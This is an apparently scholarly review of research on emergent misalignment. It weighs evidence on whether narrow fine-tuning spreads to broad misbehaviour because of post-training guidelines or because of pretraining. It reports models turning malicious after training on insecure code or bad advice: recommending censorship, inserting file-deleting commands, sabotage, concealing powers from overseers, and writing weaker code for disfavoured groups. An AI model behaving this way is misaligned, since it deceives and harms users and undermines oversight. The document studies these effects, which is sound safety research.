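They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Alibaba Cloud's programming model, which comes both as a base model and as a post-trained assistant called Instruct. They fine-tuned copies of both versions on the insecure code from their main experiment, and other copies on the matching secure code. The comparison covers five models fine-tuned from the base version and six from Instruct.

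After fine-tuning on nothing but code, the base model replied to every question with code, even when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. So the researchers put each of their eight questions inside a request to build a small web application with Flask, a Python toolkit for websites, so that the text in the application's code could contain an answer.

The answers were also hard to judge. The model would often list harmless things to do as ruler of the world but include a command that deletes every file on the computer. A judge would usually rate such an answer as coherent and misaligned, although the model was only writing insecure code, as it had been trained to do, in response to a different kind of question. Betley and colleagues therefore raised the minimum coherence score from 50 to 95 out of 100, then checked by hand that the remaining misaligned answers usually contained something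 bad besides insecure code.

After this filtering, the base models trained on insecure code still gave misaligned answers at a high rate, unlike those trained on secure code. The secure-code control matters more here than it did for GPT-4o, because the fine-tuning examples are requests with answers and so give a base model a crude kind of instruction training. Both groups had that training, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. The examples also don't mark a range of harms as unacceptable, so the fine-tuning can't have linked harms together by prohibiting them.

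The base models also misbehaved more than the Instruct models. Betley and colleagues warn against trusting the absolute rates, because insecure code is hard to distinguish from broader misalignment. For example, a line of web code that makes a visitor's browser display "join my cult" is both. The Flask wrapping also raised the Instruct models' rate of misaligned answers. Asking for answers as Python code had the same effect on every insecure-code model they tested, including some that had seemed unaffected. They leave open whether the gap between base and Instruct models would hold for other models and other kinds of prompt.

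Even if the gap is real, it doesn't mean that harms are more closely linked in the base model. Post-training gives Instruct many examples of a decent assistant, which the base model lacks. In the Bayesian illustration of the persona view, one piece of insecure code raised the probability of the malicious character from 0.005 to 0.19. Suppose that in a base model the careful, careless and malicious characters start with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. One piece of insecure code then raises the probability of the malicious character to 0.56, although each character has the same habits as before. The base model would misbehave more often, but the same kinds of misbehaviour would occur together.

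### One row of the matrix

Betley and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment does not require post-training for alignment. If their filtering worked, they are right. Their manual check found only that the answers left after filtering "usually" went beyond insecure code, so some may be false positives, but there would have to be a great many to explain the difference from the secure-code models.

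The experiment doesn't refute the shaping claim, because it didn't measure which faults rose together. It measured the rate of misaligned answers to each of eight questions after training on one fault, which gives at most one row of a transfer matrix. The rate for the question about ruling the world doesn't distinguish a plan for mass murder from a plan for censorship. The nearest thing to evidence about the pattern is a set of sample answers, which Betley and colleagues describe as often similar to those of the post-trained models on questions about dinner guests, quick money, ruling the world and thoughts about AI. This suggests that models with and without post-training go wrong in roughly the same way, but a few samples can't rule out a sizeable difference.

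To test the shaping claim, researchers would have to train both the base model and Instruct on several different faults and score the answers for each kind of misbehaviour separately, as Domingues and colleagues did for assistants. A block that appeared only in Instruct would have come from post-training.

### Models without safety training

Helpful-only models have had post-training but no training to refuse harmful requests, so they can be used to test the effect of refusal training specifically. If refusal training makes models associate different kinds of harm with each other, misbehaviour should spread less in helpful-only models after narrow fine-tuning.

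Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o whose developers had removed safety-related requests and refusals from its post-training data and used a reward model to train it to answer every query. Before fine-tuning on bad advice, it already scored 7% on their misalignment measure because of a few narrow problems, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. After the fine-tuning, it was about as broadly misaligned as ordinary GPT-4o fine-tuned in the same way.

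Their other test used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and on a helpful-only version of it. One grader rewarded inaccurate answers and another rewarded accurate ones, in code, health, law and car maintenance. Long training made the models incoherent, so Wang and colleagues compared the latest checkpoints with at most 5% incoherent answers. The models rewarded for inaccuracy became misaligned in many of these areas, and the helpful-only versions were substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained ones.

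Betley and colleagues cite this work as showing that misalignment is stronger in helpful-only models. That is true of o3-mini but not of GPT-4o, where safety training made no meaningful difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's starting behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning, because the model learns from answers it wrote itself. A safety-trained model rarely writes harmful answers, so the grader has few to reward.

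These results count against the version of the post-training view in which explicit prohibitions link different faults together. In the toy network, a fault that the guidelines left out did not become more common when another fault was reversed. If the same were true of language models, a model that nobody had trained to refuse criminal requests should have learned to give bad car advice without also recommending crimes.

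A defender can reply that helpful-only training still has moral content. If a user asks how to make money quickly, a reward model trained for helpfulness will presumably score freelance work higher than bank robbery, because robbery is bad advice. The developers removed requests about harm, but some comparisons in which a decent answer beat a wicked one remained. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the claim. The links would then come from a general preference for good answers, which nearly any set of guidelines would produce, rather than from a particular list of prohibitions.

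Most of the datasets that cause emergent misalignment contain answers from a language model prompted to be wrong, so fine-tuning on them might simply copy that model's bad character. The reinforcement-learning result is harder to explain this way, because a grader's score carries much less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that broad misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. This suggests that the faults were already linked, but it doesn't show whether pretraining or helpfulness training linked them.

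### Assistants in the pretraining text

Wang and colleagues mention in a footnote that the helpful-only o3-mini still refuses some kinds of request, although it was trained without safety data. They don't explain why. Pretraining text is a likely source of the refusals, because the web now contains chat transcripts, articles about chatbots and much text written by chatbots. A recent base model given the opening of a chat will often continue it as a polite assistant would. Such a model has had no preference training itself, but its pretraining data includes text written by other companies' preference-trained models.

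Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) report how often pretrained models refuse harmful requests, which matters for the Qwen experiment. Their paper, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, is another version of their pruning study. They began each answer with the opening words of a harmful reply, then searched the rest for refusals and for warnings that something was illegal or unethical. They did this before and after removing the weights that support harmful answers. The removal lowered scores on trivia questions by at most five percentage points.

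| Pretrained model | Refusals or warnings before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19% | 25% |
| Mistral 7B | 23% | 13% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 33% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48% | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 40% | 96% |

The "before" column is weaker evidence of contamination than it looks. Ordinary human writing about burglary or drugs often mentions that they are illegal, so a model that had never read a chat transcript would still produce some warnings. This may fully explain the figures for Llama and Mistral. Olmo's 33% is not far below Qwen's 40%.

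The models differ more clearly in the "after" column. Removing the harmful weights made the two Qwen models refuse far more, as it does in most post-trained assistants. The same procedure made refusals and warnings rarer in the Olmo model, which was taken from the end of its main pretraining run. Qwen therefore seems to have an existing tendency to refuse, which Olmo lacks at that stage. This supports the earlier suggestion that Qwen's pretraining data contained refusals. Orgad and colleagues did not test the programming model that Betley and colleagues used, but it is also a Qwen model.

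The Qwen base model's refusals are evidence that material from assistants got into its pretraining, so it may not have been free of the influence of post-training. Someone who believes that misbehaviour spreads only in models with post-training could use this to explain the Qwen result, but the defence is weak. GPT-4o mostly kept its refusals when insecure code made it misaligned, which suggests that a habit of refusing is separate from a link between bad code and bad advice. Qwen's refusals are therefore not evidence that the assistant material caused the misalignment to spread.

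Contamination could have contributed in another way. A base model's pretraining text may include thousands of conversations with well-behaved chatbots, as well as posts from people who used jailbreaks to make a chatbot act "evil". A long run of silent sabotage would be almost impossible from a well-behaved chatbot but much more likely from an "evil" one, so fine-tuning would push the model towards the "evil" character. That character exists in the pretraining text only because companies had post-trained chatbots and users had tried to break them. Newer base models' pretraining text may also include discussions of emergent misalignment itself, though this model is too old for that.

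On this version of the necessity claim, harms would not be tied together unless someone had already post-trained a model and published its words. That is much harder to refute, and most people who hold the post-training view probably don't mean it. But it would make guidelines harder to compare. A laboratory that trained a contaminated base model on Confucian guidelines would be adding them to whatever the model had absorbed from American and Chinese chatbots. If the familiar cluster still appeared, those other developers' guidelines might have caused it, and the experiment would underestimate how much guidelines matter.

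### What a clean base model would require

The simplest safeguard is to use a model pretrained only on text from before the end of 2022, when chatbots became common. Newer text can also work if researchers can search it and remove chat transcripts, lists of instructions with model answers, and other machine-written material. Either way, the data has to be public or at least well documented. The later stages of pretraining need particular attention because developers sometimes deliberately add instructions and worked answers there, as they did for Olmo 3.

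The narrow fine-tuning data would also expose a clean base model to an assistant's style and values, because a post-trained model wrote most of the bad advice in these studies. Zhang and colleagues made a human-written alternative from chemistry questions on a public question-and-answer site, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers. In models that had already been post-trained, both versions caused broad misalignment, but the downvoted answers caused more. The upvoted answers would make a good control for a base model, because both sets were written by people on the same site.

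Insecure code is a poor choice of fault to train into a base model. Researchers have to put their questions inside a Flask application, and Orgad and colleagues cite earlier work that found emergent misalignment from insecure code only in the programming versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. Bad advice works on ordinary models, and Betley and colleagues report that other researchers used it to produce misalignment in chat models as small as half a billion parameters. A base model fine-tuned on advice should also answer in prose, so researchers could ask the usual questions directly and would not have to decide whether a line of code was also a threat.

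A secure result would then require tests with a second and a third kind of misbehaviour. If a clean base model learned to give bad medical advice and then began to recommend fraud, there would be no obvious way left to defend the claim that misbehaviour spreads only in models that had post-training.

### Pretraining with and without talk of AI

*Alignment Pretraining* comes close to supplying a model of this kind. The researchers pretrained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of documented text. The models differed only in their training text about AI. For the filtered model, the researchers removed any document that mentioned an AI company, a technical term such as "LLM" or a fictional villain such as HAL 9000. They also removed documents that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills" or "deceives". They replaced the removed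 documents, 9.3% of the main pretraining data, with others from the same collection. For two other models, they kept the unfiltered text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult choices and chose badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

The researchers tested the effect by giving the base models short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. For example, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the first AI's values while pretending otherwise. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios drawn from articles but not those drawn from textbooks.

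| Model | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good AI | 9% | 6% |

Pretraining text clearly changed how the models predicted an AI would act. The researchers then gave all four the same post-training, based on the public data for Olmo 3, and fine-tuned each on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Every model became misaligned with every dataset. The rates varied, but no model did consistently better than the others. The model pretrained on text about good AI recommended "absolute censorship" after its financial training when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

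The filtered model's result is more informative than the failure of good stories to protect against misbehaviour. The model was trained on almost no text about badly behaved AI, yet it misbehaved like the others. Science-fiction villains in the training data therefore do not explain the link between bad financial advice and censorship, unless the filter missed a great deal or post-training reintroduced such characters.

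The experiment can't show whether pretraining or post-training creates the link. All four models had the same post-training and the same ordinary web text about human wrongdoing in their training data, so both explanations predict that all four would misbehave. The researchers report only a single rate of misaligned answers for each combination, which wouldn't reveal whether different stories about AI changed the kind of misbehaviour. They also trained each model only once because of the cost.

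The researchers have released their models, so someone could cheaply fine-tune the filtered base model on bad advice before it has any post-training. Some machine-written text may remain in its training data, because the filter looked only for talk about AI. But that data is documented, and the model would be a much better test case than Qwen.

Two results on the same scenarios suggest that the effect of post-training depends on pretraining. After post-training, the model trained on extra stories about bad AI chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model did. The researchers suggest that early exposure to a fault may make it easier for post-training to target, which fits the idea that post-training works with categories a model already has. The model trained on stories about good AI became slightly worse after post-training. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch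 between the safety data, which dealt mostly with toxic content and dangerous requests, and the scenarios, which tested deception and the pursuit of power. The evidence is mixed on whether learning to avoid some harms means learning to avoid them all. If it did, the mismatch shouldn't have mattered, but the most misaligned base models did improve on the same scenarios after the same post-training.

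### What a pretrained model's activity can predict

Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of the later misbehaviour in the pretrained model, without changing how it was pretrained. They fine-tuned two Qwen 2.5 models, including the Instruct version of the programming model, on several narrow datasets, then scored the models' answers to 1,414 everyday questions and 320 questions designed to test for harmful behaviour.

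For each question $i$, they recorded the model's internal activity $a_i$ before the narrow fine-tuning and computed

$$v_{ij}=(a_i\cdot d_j)^2$$

for 150 directions $d_j$, which they took from randomly chosen activations. The number $v_{ij}$ is large when the activity lies strongly along direction $j$. They fitted a regression that used these numbers to predict how harmless or aligned the answer to each question would be after fine-tuning. The range mentioned earlier, 20% to 50% of the variation explained, comes from questions that had not been used to fit the regression, and it applies to activity from both the pretrained model and Instruct.

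This is good evidence that the unevenness of emergent misalignment comes partly from pretraining, but weaker evidence about where the clusters come from. A model's activity while it reads a question reflects the question's topic, and some topics are more likely to draw harmful answers than others. A regression could predict well by learning that questions about drugs get more harmful answers than questions about gardening, even if post-training had created every link between one kind of misbehaviour and another.

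The study also compared the pretrained model's answers with those of the fine-tuned models, question by question. To a modest degree, the misaligned assistants did badly on the same questions as the pretrained model. On both of the larger sets of questions, the average correlation between the harmlessness scores was 0.30, which corresponds to about 9% of the variation. The correlation was statistically significant for three of five models on the everyday questions and for six of seven on the questions about harm. It was significant for none of 16 models on the 24 questions from the original emergent-misalignment work, but 24 questions are too few to detect a correlation of that size reliably.

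Two further limitations weaken this result as evidence for the pretraining view. The pretrained models were from the Qwen 2.5 family, which shows early refusals, so what they share with Instruct may include material from assistants. The scores also measure how harmful an answer is, not what kind of harm it involves. If one set of guidelines produced cruel answers and another produced disloyal but equally harmful answers to the same questions, the regression could predict both equally well.

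### A world in which the researchers wrote all the text

Askin and colleagues avoid contamination by generating every token of the pretraining data themselves. In their artificial world, each prompt consists of a task label and a chain of three to six "steps". Each step represents an idea, and a small grammar can express it as several different strings of tokens. The world also has different subjects, each with its own steps and its own rules about which step tends to follow which.

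Every task has two valid answers. In the easiest task, one answer is the last step in the chain and the other is the first. In another, one answer is the most frequent step and the other is the least frequent. The researchers call the first answer in each pair aligned and the second misaligned, though neither is inherently better. They pretrained a small GPT-2 model on both kinds of answer, then trained it to give the aligned answer for all 96 combinations of eight subjects and twelve tasks. Finally, they fine-tuned it for eight training steps to give the misaligned answer in one combination, and measured how often it gave misaligned answers in the others.

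The pretraining experiment described earlier varied the share of misaligned answers in the pretraining data and found a clear effect only for the hardest task. After the model learned to misbehave on that task, its rate of misaligned answers elsewhere rose from about 7% to about 15% as the share increased. For the easiest task, the rate stayed between 15% and 18%. Askin and colleagues suggest that a model relies more on its pretraining when a task is hard to learn.

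These raw rates might include misaligned answers from pretraining that the alignment stage failed to remove. More misaligned pretraining could then raise the rates without any extra spread. But both experiments started from the same aligned models and tested nearly the same combinations, so leftover answers should have raised the rates for the easy task too. Since those rates stayed flat, the rise for the hard task probably reflects extra spread. The averages show how far misbehaviour spread, but not whether the pretraining mixture changed which tasks it spread to.

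Another result from the same world bears more directly on where the clusters come from. Nothing in the pretraining text groups the misaligned answers for different tasks together, but the alignment stage trained the model away from all of them. If this shared training were enough to create a single tendency, reversing it on one task should bring back misaligned answers on every task.

In a model pretrained on equal shares of aligned and misaligned answers, misbehaviour spread mainly between similar tasks. Training on the misaligned answer to the first-or-last task for one subject raised the rate of misaligned answers on that task by an average of 37 percentage points across subjects. The rate also rose by 41 points on the task about the most and least frequent steps, and by 34 points on the task that asks for either the two ends of the chain or its middle. On the other five tasks in the comparison,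 it rose by between zero and about five points. Askin and colleagues attribute this pattern to the similar way in which the first three tasks select a step. The alignment stage had ruled out all the misaligned answers together, but this had little effect on where misbehaviour spread.

This counts against the strong version of the post-training view, in which prohibiting behaviours together is enough to link them. It also roughly fits the pretraining view's prediction for scrambled guidelines, since an arbitrary set of prohibited behaviours stayed mostly separate. However, the model is tiny, and its alignment stage used demonstrations of good answers, not preference pairs. Training on pairs would show the model both the aligned and misaligned answers in every task and explicitly push it away from the misaligned one. That might link the misaligned answers more strongly, and testing it in a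 world this small would take little compute.

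## Does changing the guidelines change what spreads?

Askin and colleagues trained their artificial models away from only one set of answers. A direct test of the shaping claim would train copies of one base model on different moral guidelines, then train the same fault into each copy and record which other faults became more common. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment. *Alignment Pretraining* comes close, but it used four kinds of pretraining text and kept post-training identical. Other researchers have varied the guidelines without training in a fault, or trained in faults but recorded only an overall score. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 is an accidental case, because its political rules differ from those of American models.

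### Refusals learned under four constitutions

Del Pinal and colleagues asked whether good behaviour spreads from one subject to others the way bad behaviour does, and whether the ethical theory behind it matters. They fine-tuned the base model Mistral 7B on general instructions. The resulting helpful-only model gave harmful answers to 92.1% of their test requests.

Each of the four constitutions has ten articles. In the consequentialist one, only outcomes make an act right. The deontological one forbids acts such as torture and coercion, whatever good they might do. The virtue constitution draws on Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* and requires the assistant to judge every instruction before following it. The subordinate constitution adapts Aristotle's account of the "natural slave", so the assistant takes its ultimate goals from humans.

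A larger, lightly safety-trained model criticised and rewrote the helpful-only model's answers under each constitution. Del Pinal and colleagues then trained three models per constitution on 1,000 examples each, half of which were ordinary helpful answers. The other half were answers to many kinds of harmful request for the broad model, only harassment requests for one narrow model, and only requests about illegal acts for the other. To keep the later tests fair, they removed anything about chemical or biological weapons from the harassment requests and searched the requests about illegal acts for misinformation, but found none.

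The models gave five answers to each of 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts. A Claude model judged whether each answer was harmful.

| Constitution | Broad training | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue | 4.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% |
| Deontological | 6.3% | 22.8% | 10.2% |
| Consequentialist | 7.8% | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Subordinate | 15.8% | 35.8% | 19.4% |

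Even the worst narrow model, the subordinate one trained on harassment, gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the helpful-only model. Training models to refuse one kind of harmful request led them to refuse other kinds, whichever constitution the reasons came from.

The ranking of the constitutions depended on the training data. After broad training, the virtue model was the safest, and the consequentialist and deontological models did not differ significantly. After training on harassment alone, the consequentialist model was the safest. These three models resisted misinformation about equally well after broad training, but the consequentialist one did worse than the other two after training on illegal acts alone. Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that developers should choose guidelines partly by how well their effects carry over to new situations.

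Some of these changes in rank reflect small differences. After harassment training, the consequentialist model led by only 3.5 points, with one training run per model. The significance tests also treated five answers to the same request as independent observations.

### A difference in pattern

The results broken down by kind of request give some evidence that the constitutions changed which behaviours occur together, as the interesting form of the shaping claim requires. The table shows the rate of harmful answers after training on harassment alone.

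| Kind of request | Helpful-only | Virtue | Deontological | Consequentialist | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 97.6% | 44.3% | 36.7% | 31.9% | 44.3% |
| Cybercrime | 89.2% | 37.3% | 29.6% | 24.2% | 38.8% |
| Illegal acts | 93.2% | 17.4% | 13.2% | 12.5% | 22.3% |
| Misinformation | 90.7% | 9.3% | 26.7% | 18.9% | 51.9% |

The virtue and subordinate models gave harmful answers about weapons and cybercrime almost equally often. On misinformation, the subordinate model gave them more than five times as often as the virtue model, a gap of 43 percentage points. So the virtue constitution made good behaviour spread further to misinformation than to weapons or cybercrime, rather than simply strengthening the same effect across all three. The choice of 54 misinformation requests can't explain a gap that large, though a second training run might shrink it.

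The constitutions may explain this. Unlike the subordinate constitution, the virtue constitution has an article on truth, which tells the assistant to present only information it judges to be accurate. When asked for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation, the model writing the virtue examples refused on grounds of "honesty and integrity". A model trained on hundreds of refusals like this could learn to be truthful as well as learning not to help with harassment. But the subordinate refusal of the same request also called the plan dishonest, so checking this explanation would require counting the reasons given across the training examples.

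### Beliefs that came with the refusals

Del Pinal and colleagues also tested whether all four constitutions bring out the same generic good assistant. They asked each model whether it would say each of 360 statements about ethics: 100 each about duty, utilitarianism and virtue, and 60 about deferring to authority. A supporter of the relevant theory would disagree with about half of the statements, so a model couldn't score well just by saying yes. The safety examples contained no questions of this kind.

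The table gives the rate at which the models trained on harassment alone sided with each theory.

| Theory | Helpful-only | Virtue | Deontological | Consequentialist | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 63% | 65% | 96% | 32% | 79% |
| Utilitarianism | 61% | 47% | 35% | 84% | 60% |
| Virtue | 93% | 95% | 89% | 76% | 89% |
| Deference | 57% | 47% | 53% | 38% | 68% |

Each theory got the most agreement from the model trained on the matching constitution. To measure how specific the change was, the researchers calculated

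$$V=\Delta_{\text{own}}-\frac{1}{3}\sum_{\text{others}}\Delta ,$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in agreement with a theory compared with the helpful-only model, in percentage points. A general rise in agreement with everything gives a $V$ of zero. For the consequentialist model in the table, agreement with utilitarianism rose by 23 points and agreement with the other theories fell by an average of about 22, so $V$ is 45. It is 44 for the deontological model, but only 9 for the virtue model and 8 for the subordinate one. The helpful-only model already agreed with 93% of the virtue statements, which left little room for a rise.

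Oddly, the broad subordinate model sided with deference only 33% of the time, less often than the helpful-only model. But it explicitly disagreed only 5% of the time, because it hedged on most questions. Perhaps a model trained to leave judgments to others is reluctant to say what it believes about anything, including deference.

Del Pinal and colleagues take these results as support for the persona selection model, with each constitution bringing out a different ethical character. But the deontological refusal to help ruin a co-worker's reputation uses Kantian language, including "categorical moral prohibitions" and the idea of using people merely as means. After 500 examples in that style, a model may have learned only to talk like Kant, not to act on his principles. A test of conduct would help distinguish these explanations, such as checking whether the deontological model keeps a promise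 in a simulated task when breaking it would produce a better outcome.

### Different reasons for the same prohibitions

Del Pinal and colleagues trained in good behaviour but never trained in a fault, which is the main limitation for the question about clusters of misbehaviour. Faults may not spread to other behaviours in the same way. HarmBench measures how models respond to harmful requests, and Orgad and colleagues found that these responses seem to depend on different weights from bad advice. A constitution could therefore change how refusals spread without changing what happens after training on bad medical advice.

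The training also used demonstrations. Preference pairs, which push a model away from the rejected answers, might produce larger differences between constitutions.

Finally, the four constitutions mostly prohibit the same things. All four led to a refusal in the co-worker example, and Del Pinal and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable ethical theories tend to recommend the same responses to HarmBench requests. The experiment therefore varied the reasons for the prohibitions much more than the prohibitions themselves. The constitutions do disagree in places. For example, under the virtue constitution the assistant should not affirm its own worthlessness, while under the subordinate one it should accept subordination as natural. But HarmBench has no category for requests that the assistant degrade itself, so it does not directly test this difference.

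The missing step is to fine-tune each model on the same bad advice and see whether the virtue and subordinate models again differ on misinformation. This would take little compute, since training the full set of models takes a few hours on a single high-end processor. The researchers have also released the constitutions and code.

### Side effects of eleven characters

*Side Effects of Character Training*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, examined what else changes when a model acquires one character. It used versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 assistant that Maiya and colleagues had already trained on preference pairs, one for each of the eleven constitutions from Open Character Training. Each constitution describes a character, such as a loving, humorous, sarcastic, sycophantic or mathematical assistant, or the saboteur mentioned earlier. The paper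 scored every version on all eleven constitutions.

The scores come from a method called EigenBench, in which models judge each other. Two models answer a moral dilemma, and another decides which answer fits a given constitution better, without knowing who wrote it. From many such comparisons, the method computes how much each judge trusts each other model. It gives more weight to judges that themselves score well, and converts the result into

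$$\text{Elo}_j = 1500 + 400\log_{10}(N t_j),$$

where $N$ is the number of models and $t_j$ is model $j$'s share of the total trust. A rise of 400 points means ten times the share.

Training on a constitution raised the score on that constitution by an average of 156 points, or about two and a half times the original model's share. The rise was largest for sycophancy, at 241, and smallest for goodness, at 15. The researchers suggest that Qwen's developers had already trained it to be good, so there was little left to gain. Training on any of the other ten constitutions, including the loving one, lowered the goodness score.

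The most surprising side effect was in the sarcastic model, which scored 140 points above the original model on the saboteur's constitution, while the saboteur gained only 115. The saboteur also gained 52 points on sarcasm. The study found a similar connection in three versions of a larger Qwen model that other researchers had made misaligned with bad medical, sports and financial advice. All three scored higher on both sarcasm and sabotage, and lower on goodness.

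This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that bad advice activates features for sarcasm in GPT-4o. Few guidelines treat sarcasm as a serious wrong, so its connection with sabotage is easier to explain by a model's training text than by a list of prohibitions.

The judges may have created part of the connection between sarcasm and sabotage, though. In one dilemma, an AI that manages a city's traffic has to decide whether to hide its growing powers from officials. The sarcastic model replied that nothing says "ethical governance" like secretly becoming "an autonomous traffic dictator". Most people would read this as an objection to hiding the powers, but a judge that missed the irony would think the model was enthusiastic. When the researchers merely instructed the original model to be sarcastic, the connection disappeared, which they attribute to judges recognising the irony as a performance.

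The weighting has a related problem. On the saboteur's constitution, EigenBench gives the most weight to the judges that score as most malicious. The researchers acknowledge that such models may not be good judges of anything.

The resulting table resembles a transfer matrix, but its columns represent whole characters, and no one had trained the eleven models on one narrow fault. It shows how each constitution changes a model before any such training. A comparison of guidelines needs this baseline because, if the sarcastic model later gave more malicious-looking answers than the loving one, some of the difference would have existed before the narrow fine-tuning.

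### Bad advice after character training

In early 2026, a team on a training programme for AI safety researchers did train faults into the same eleven characters, fine-tuning each Qwen version separately on bad medical advice, reckless advice on extreme sports and risky financial advice. After each kind of training, the models answered each of the eight questions from Betley and colleagues 50 times, giving 1,200 answers per character. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 100, and the team counted those scoring 30 or less as critically misaligned.

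The Qwen assistant without character training gave such answers 7.0% of the time. All eleven characters gave them less often, with rates from 4.4% for the humorous one to 6.0% for the saboteur. The differences between characters are too small to mean much, because eleven identical models giving 1,200 answers each would typically differ by about two percentage points between best and worst. On this measure, character training helped a little, but the choice of constitution made no detectable difference.

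The judge may have missed harm in the saboteur's answers, which could explain the surprising result. A model that is already malicious should be easy to corrupt, but the saboteur is supposed to hide its malice under its constitution, and it scored 98.1 for alignment even before the bad advice.

The team favours the explanation that practising one character in many situations teaches a model to recognise what kind of message it is dealing with, so it doesn't treat every bad example as a lesson about its own identity. A commenter on their write-up suggested instead that any extra fine-tuning makes a model harder to change afterwards. Testing this requires a control model given the same amount of training on neutral text. The team was planning to use a "neutral constitution" with statements such as "I respond to questions when asked".

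Most characters also protected Llama 3.1 8B, including the sycophantic one, which averaged 91.2 for alignment after the bad advice, compared with 85.0 for Llama without character training. But the sarcastic Llama averaged only 65.9, whereas the sarcastic Qwen had scored 85.4, in line with Qwen's other characters.

The two sarcastic models also seemed to go wrong in different ways when the team read their worst answers. Llama's were repetitive and sneering, and often started with "Oh yes". Qwen's were often not very sarcastic, and included authoritarian views on gender roles and a wish for power. Some of Llama's low score may therefore come from the judge penalizing its tone, as happened with Hunter's swearing model.

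If the difference is real, models trained on the same constitution and then on the same bad advice can misbehave in different ways. That doesn't fit a simple version of the shaping claim, in which the guidelines alone predict the pattern of misbehaviour. The difference doesn't show that pretraining is responsible, because Meta and Alibaba had already given these models their own post-training.

The team reported only one kind of score. Testing its models on a benchmark that scores behaviours separately, such as the one from Domingues and colleagues, would take very little work and give a rough first answer about the pattern of misbehaviour.

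### Insecure code for disfavoured groups

The Chinese government requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so Chinese developers work under rules that American ones don't. These rules measurably affect DeepSeek's models. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), found that they repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1, the company's reasoning model from January 2025, with a set of mostly Western models. R1's answers differed more from the other models' answers on China-sensitive questions in all ten categories tested, but not on sensitive questions about American politics.

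If guidelines determine which faults go together, R1 might have links that American models lack. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a possible example. The security company tested R1 on 50 programming tasks and varied one irrelevant detail, the client the code was for. The 121 versions included a financial institution, a company based in Taiwan and an organisation run by Uyghurs. R1 answered every combination five times, and another language model rated the security of the code. On 85 answers that a person had also rated, this second model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

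CrowdStrike found severe security flaws in 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers when the prompt mentioned no client, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. It also reports significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the model directly, without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, so the refusals came from the model itself.

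CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write bad code for these groups. It suggests instead that political training taught the model to associate their names with bad things, and that this association then affected its code, as a form of emergent misalignment. If so, the guidelines would have created the link, because nothing about Tibet makes a program insecure. In the usual experiments, though, researchers fine-tune a model on one fault and see whether others appear, whereas here they changed a word in the prompt and measured only the code.

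### How large is the Tibet effect?

The requests behind the 19% and 27.2% figures differ in both the place and the kind of system. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes a *Washington Post* report on CrowdStrike's work from September 2025, in which 22.8% of R1's answers had flaws when the request was for an industrial control system and named no group or region. If that figure comes from the same test, mentioning Tibet added only 4.4 points.

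CrowdStrike collected 250 answers for each version of the prompt, so 22.8% and 27.2% correspond to 57 and 68 flawed answers, a difference that could easily be chance. The significant results that CrowdStrike reports for Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong may be sounder, but its post doesn't say how large they were. In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) suspected that the company had picked out particularly bad results, and noted the lack of figures for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other settings.

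In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz tried to repeat the finding by testing two of CrowdStrike's political triggers and a control on 20 tasks, five times each. A judge's scores on the same five-point scale showed no noticeable difference, and neither did a simpler judge's yes-or-no answers to a specific security question.

This is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's result. With 100 answers per trigger, the test could easily have missed a rise of eight points. In one experiment, the judge rated 85% of the code as vulnerable even with no trigger, which left little room for an increase. A commenter who read the code agreed that it was very insecure. gersonkroiz warns that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method and that the replication team had no background in security. The gap between the 19% and 85% baselines suggests that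 the result depends heavily on the tasks and the judge.

### Other explanations for the insecure code

Even if the effect is real, political training is only one possible cause. The experts the *Washington Post* consulted also suggested deliberate sabotage under government orders, and uneven training data, since code from projects in Tibet might be scarcer or worse than American code. They also thought R1 might infer on its own that a region described as rebellious should get flawed code.

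A reader's comment on Slashdot offers a version of the pretraining view, in which Chinese text is full of condemnation of Falun Gong, so the model may associate the name with bad things and write bad code. The result for the militant group Islamic State fits this explanation well. According to Slashdot, 42.1% of the answers had flaws when the industrial control system was for Islamic State, a much larger effect than for Tibet. Chinese and English texts both condemn Islamic State, so R1 could have learned the association without any specifically Chinese guidelines. Western models refused to help the group, so their code can't be compared directly with R1's.

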